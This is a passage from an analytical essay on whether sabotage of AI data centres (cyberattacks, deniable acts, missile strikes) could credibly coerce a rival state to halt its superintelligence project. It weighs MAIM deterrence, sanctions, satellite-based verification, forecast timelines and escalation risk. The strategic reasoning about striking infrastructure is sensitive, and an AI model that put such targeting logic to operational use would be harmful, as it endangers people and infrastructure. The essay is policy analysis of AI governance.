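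The ability to carry out a missile strike is easier to believe in. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles, and that burying them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. The doubt is whether a government would order the strike. Suppose it thinks that a strike would certainly stop its rival's project but would carry a one in five chance of war. It should strike only if letting the rival win would be at least a fifth as bad as the war. Losing a commercial or military advantage would rarely be that bad when the rival is a nuclear power, but permanent subjection to the rival's superintelligence might be. The threat is therefore believable only if the target thinks that the saboteur takes that prospect seriously.

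Barnett and Scher question whether leaders would go that far, since destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current US-China relations. They add that past sabotage has usually taken place in wartime. The attacks of 2026 fit this pattern, but Stuxnet is an important exception. It did not start a war, but Iran was much weaker than the states that attacked it and took months to learn what had happened.

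*Against racing to AGI* names sanctions as a possible way to enforce AI agreements but does not discuss one advantage they have over sabotage, which is that the state imposing them can lift them. This gives the target a reason to comply that a destroyed building does not. Sanctions are also unlikely to start a war. But a government can threaten sanctions without sabotaging anything first, and sabotage would do little to make that threat more credible. If sanctions are the main threat, sabotage may add more risk than leverage.

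Starting in secret also means that the saboteur needs a larger threat later. If the target's lead is worth 70, two open strikes would persuade it as long as the withheld force could inflict damage of a little more than 80. After two deniable acts, that damage would have to exceed 202. A threat that large would probably involve missiles, and the target would have more reason to doubt that the saboteur would carry it out.

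### Complying and proving it

A government that believed the message and gave way could halt a training run or close a data centre, but this might not satisfy the saboteur. In the Gulf attacks, Amazon customers who lost a site moved their work to other regions. An AI developer that closed a data centre under pressure could do the same. Copies of its model would also remain, and no outsider could be sure that it had deleted them.

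Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment but not what the chips inside are computing. Epoch's estimates of a site's power capacity fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time, so a site it puts at 1,000 megawatts might have 750. Tracking changes at a single site should be more accurate, and intelligence agencies have better sources than the public. But even a perfect measurement of power would not show whether the site was running a consumer chatbot or the research that the saboteur wanted to stop.

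The two most likely rivals, the United States and China, are also unequally visible. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version of Epoch's database were Chinese. That count reflects what open sources can verify, not where companies are building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) covers one of the larger known Chinese sites, in Inner Mongolia. The site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick, compared with nearly 1.5 million for Colossus 2. Washington would therefore have less to threaten at any one known Chinese site than Beijing would in the United States, and might have more trouble confirming that China had complied.

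*Against racing to AGI* raises the more basic difficulty that research on better algorithms and chips does not depend on any particular data centre, so it could continue while the big machines stood idle. The paper concludes that deterrence could slow AI progress but is unlikely to halt it permanently. A demand to admit inspectors to a named site would be much easier to verify than a demand to stop all dangerous research, which would be almost impossible to check. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that AI systems could one day do the inspecting without revealing commercial secrets, though they call this idea speculative.

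### Is there time for a slow ladder?

Forecasts of when superintelligence might arrive differ by many years. Barnett and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI smarter than the smartest people might come in the 2020s or the 2030s. In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold cited forecasts of superintelligence as early as 2027. A government would be unwise to treat the earliest date as firm or to plan on having a decade.

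If the target needs three months after each open attack to investigate, negotiate, decide and show that it has complied, a campaign of two attacks starting in January 2027 would be over by the end of June. Fifteen deniable acts at one a month would last until the end of March 2028, and the AI that the saboteur feared might well exist by then. If the earliest forecasts are right, the saboteur may have time for a short, open campaign but probably not for a long, deniable one.

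Even six months could be too long if progress came suddenly. Barnett and Scher argue that a state has to detect and respond to dangerous work faster than its rival's breakout time, the time the rival would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Arnold also explains in AI Frontiers that uncertainty about this timing could lead each government to decide to attack first, because it suspects its rival will attack if the rival thinks a breakthrough is near. A warning strike would strengthen that suspicion by showing the target that its rival was already worried enough to act.

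A pause in a nuclear exchange gives the enemy time to reconsider, but a saboteur who pauses for an answer gives the target time to finish its AI project. The target's best reply to the warning may be to work faster.

A larger first attack would partly solve this problem. By the earlier formula, destroying a quarter of a project's capacity would set it back about three months. That is the time allowed here for one round of bargaining, so the target would have time to respond. But a rival is unlikely to regard the loss of a quarter of its leading AI project as a mild warning.

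### When it could succeed and when it would fail

Sabotage has the best chance of success against a government that already partly wants to stop. *Against racing to AGI* argues that MAIM can work only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, that is, if they expect an attack when they go too far. Suppose a rival's leaders share some of the saboteur's fear of losing control of advanced AI, so that they would lose 30 instead of 40 by giving up their lead. A single open strike would raise the expected loss from the threat to 37.9, which would be enough to persuade them. Two privately admitted acts would have the same effect with less public pressure to retaliate.

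The saboteur could make compliance more likely by asking for something narrow, such as a pause in one identified training run and inspections at one site. If it also accepted the same limits on its own project, the rival would lose less by complying, because it would no longer be giving up the lead. The saboteur would also have to threaten further harm that the rival could not prevent by repairing its computer systems, with sanctions ready as a step before missiles. The attack could then persuade a hesitant government to negotiate, though the offer of mutual limits might matter more than the damage.

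Sabotage needs fewer conditions to fail as a signal than to succeed. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance may value its lead above anything its rival could credibly destroy. In that case, it would copy its models, move its work to other sites and fix the weakness the sabotage had revealed. It could then attack a data centre in return, as Ukraine did, and call its own attack the limited one.

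The more decisive superintelligence looks, the more the saboteur will risk to prevent it and the less willing the target will be to give it up. In the example, if the target came to expect a loss of 80 from yielding instead of 40, threatening it with a loss of 60 would not be enough, however much resolve the saboteur had shown. The saboteur would have to threaten a larger loss, and if the target still refused, the saboteur would have to back down or use the missiles it had hoped not to fire.
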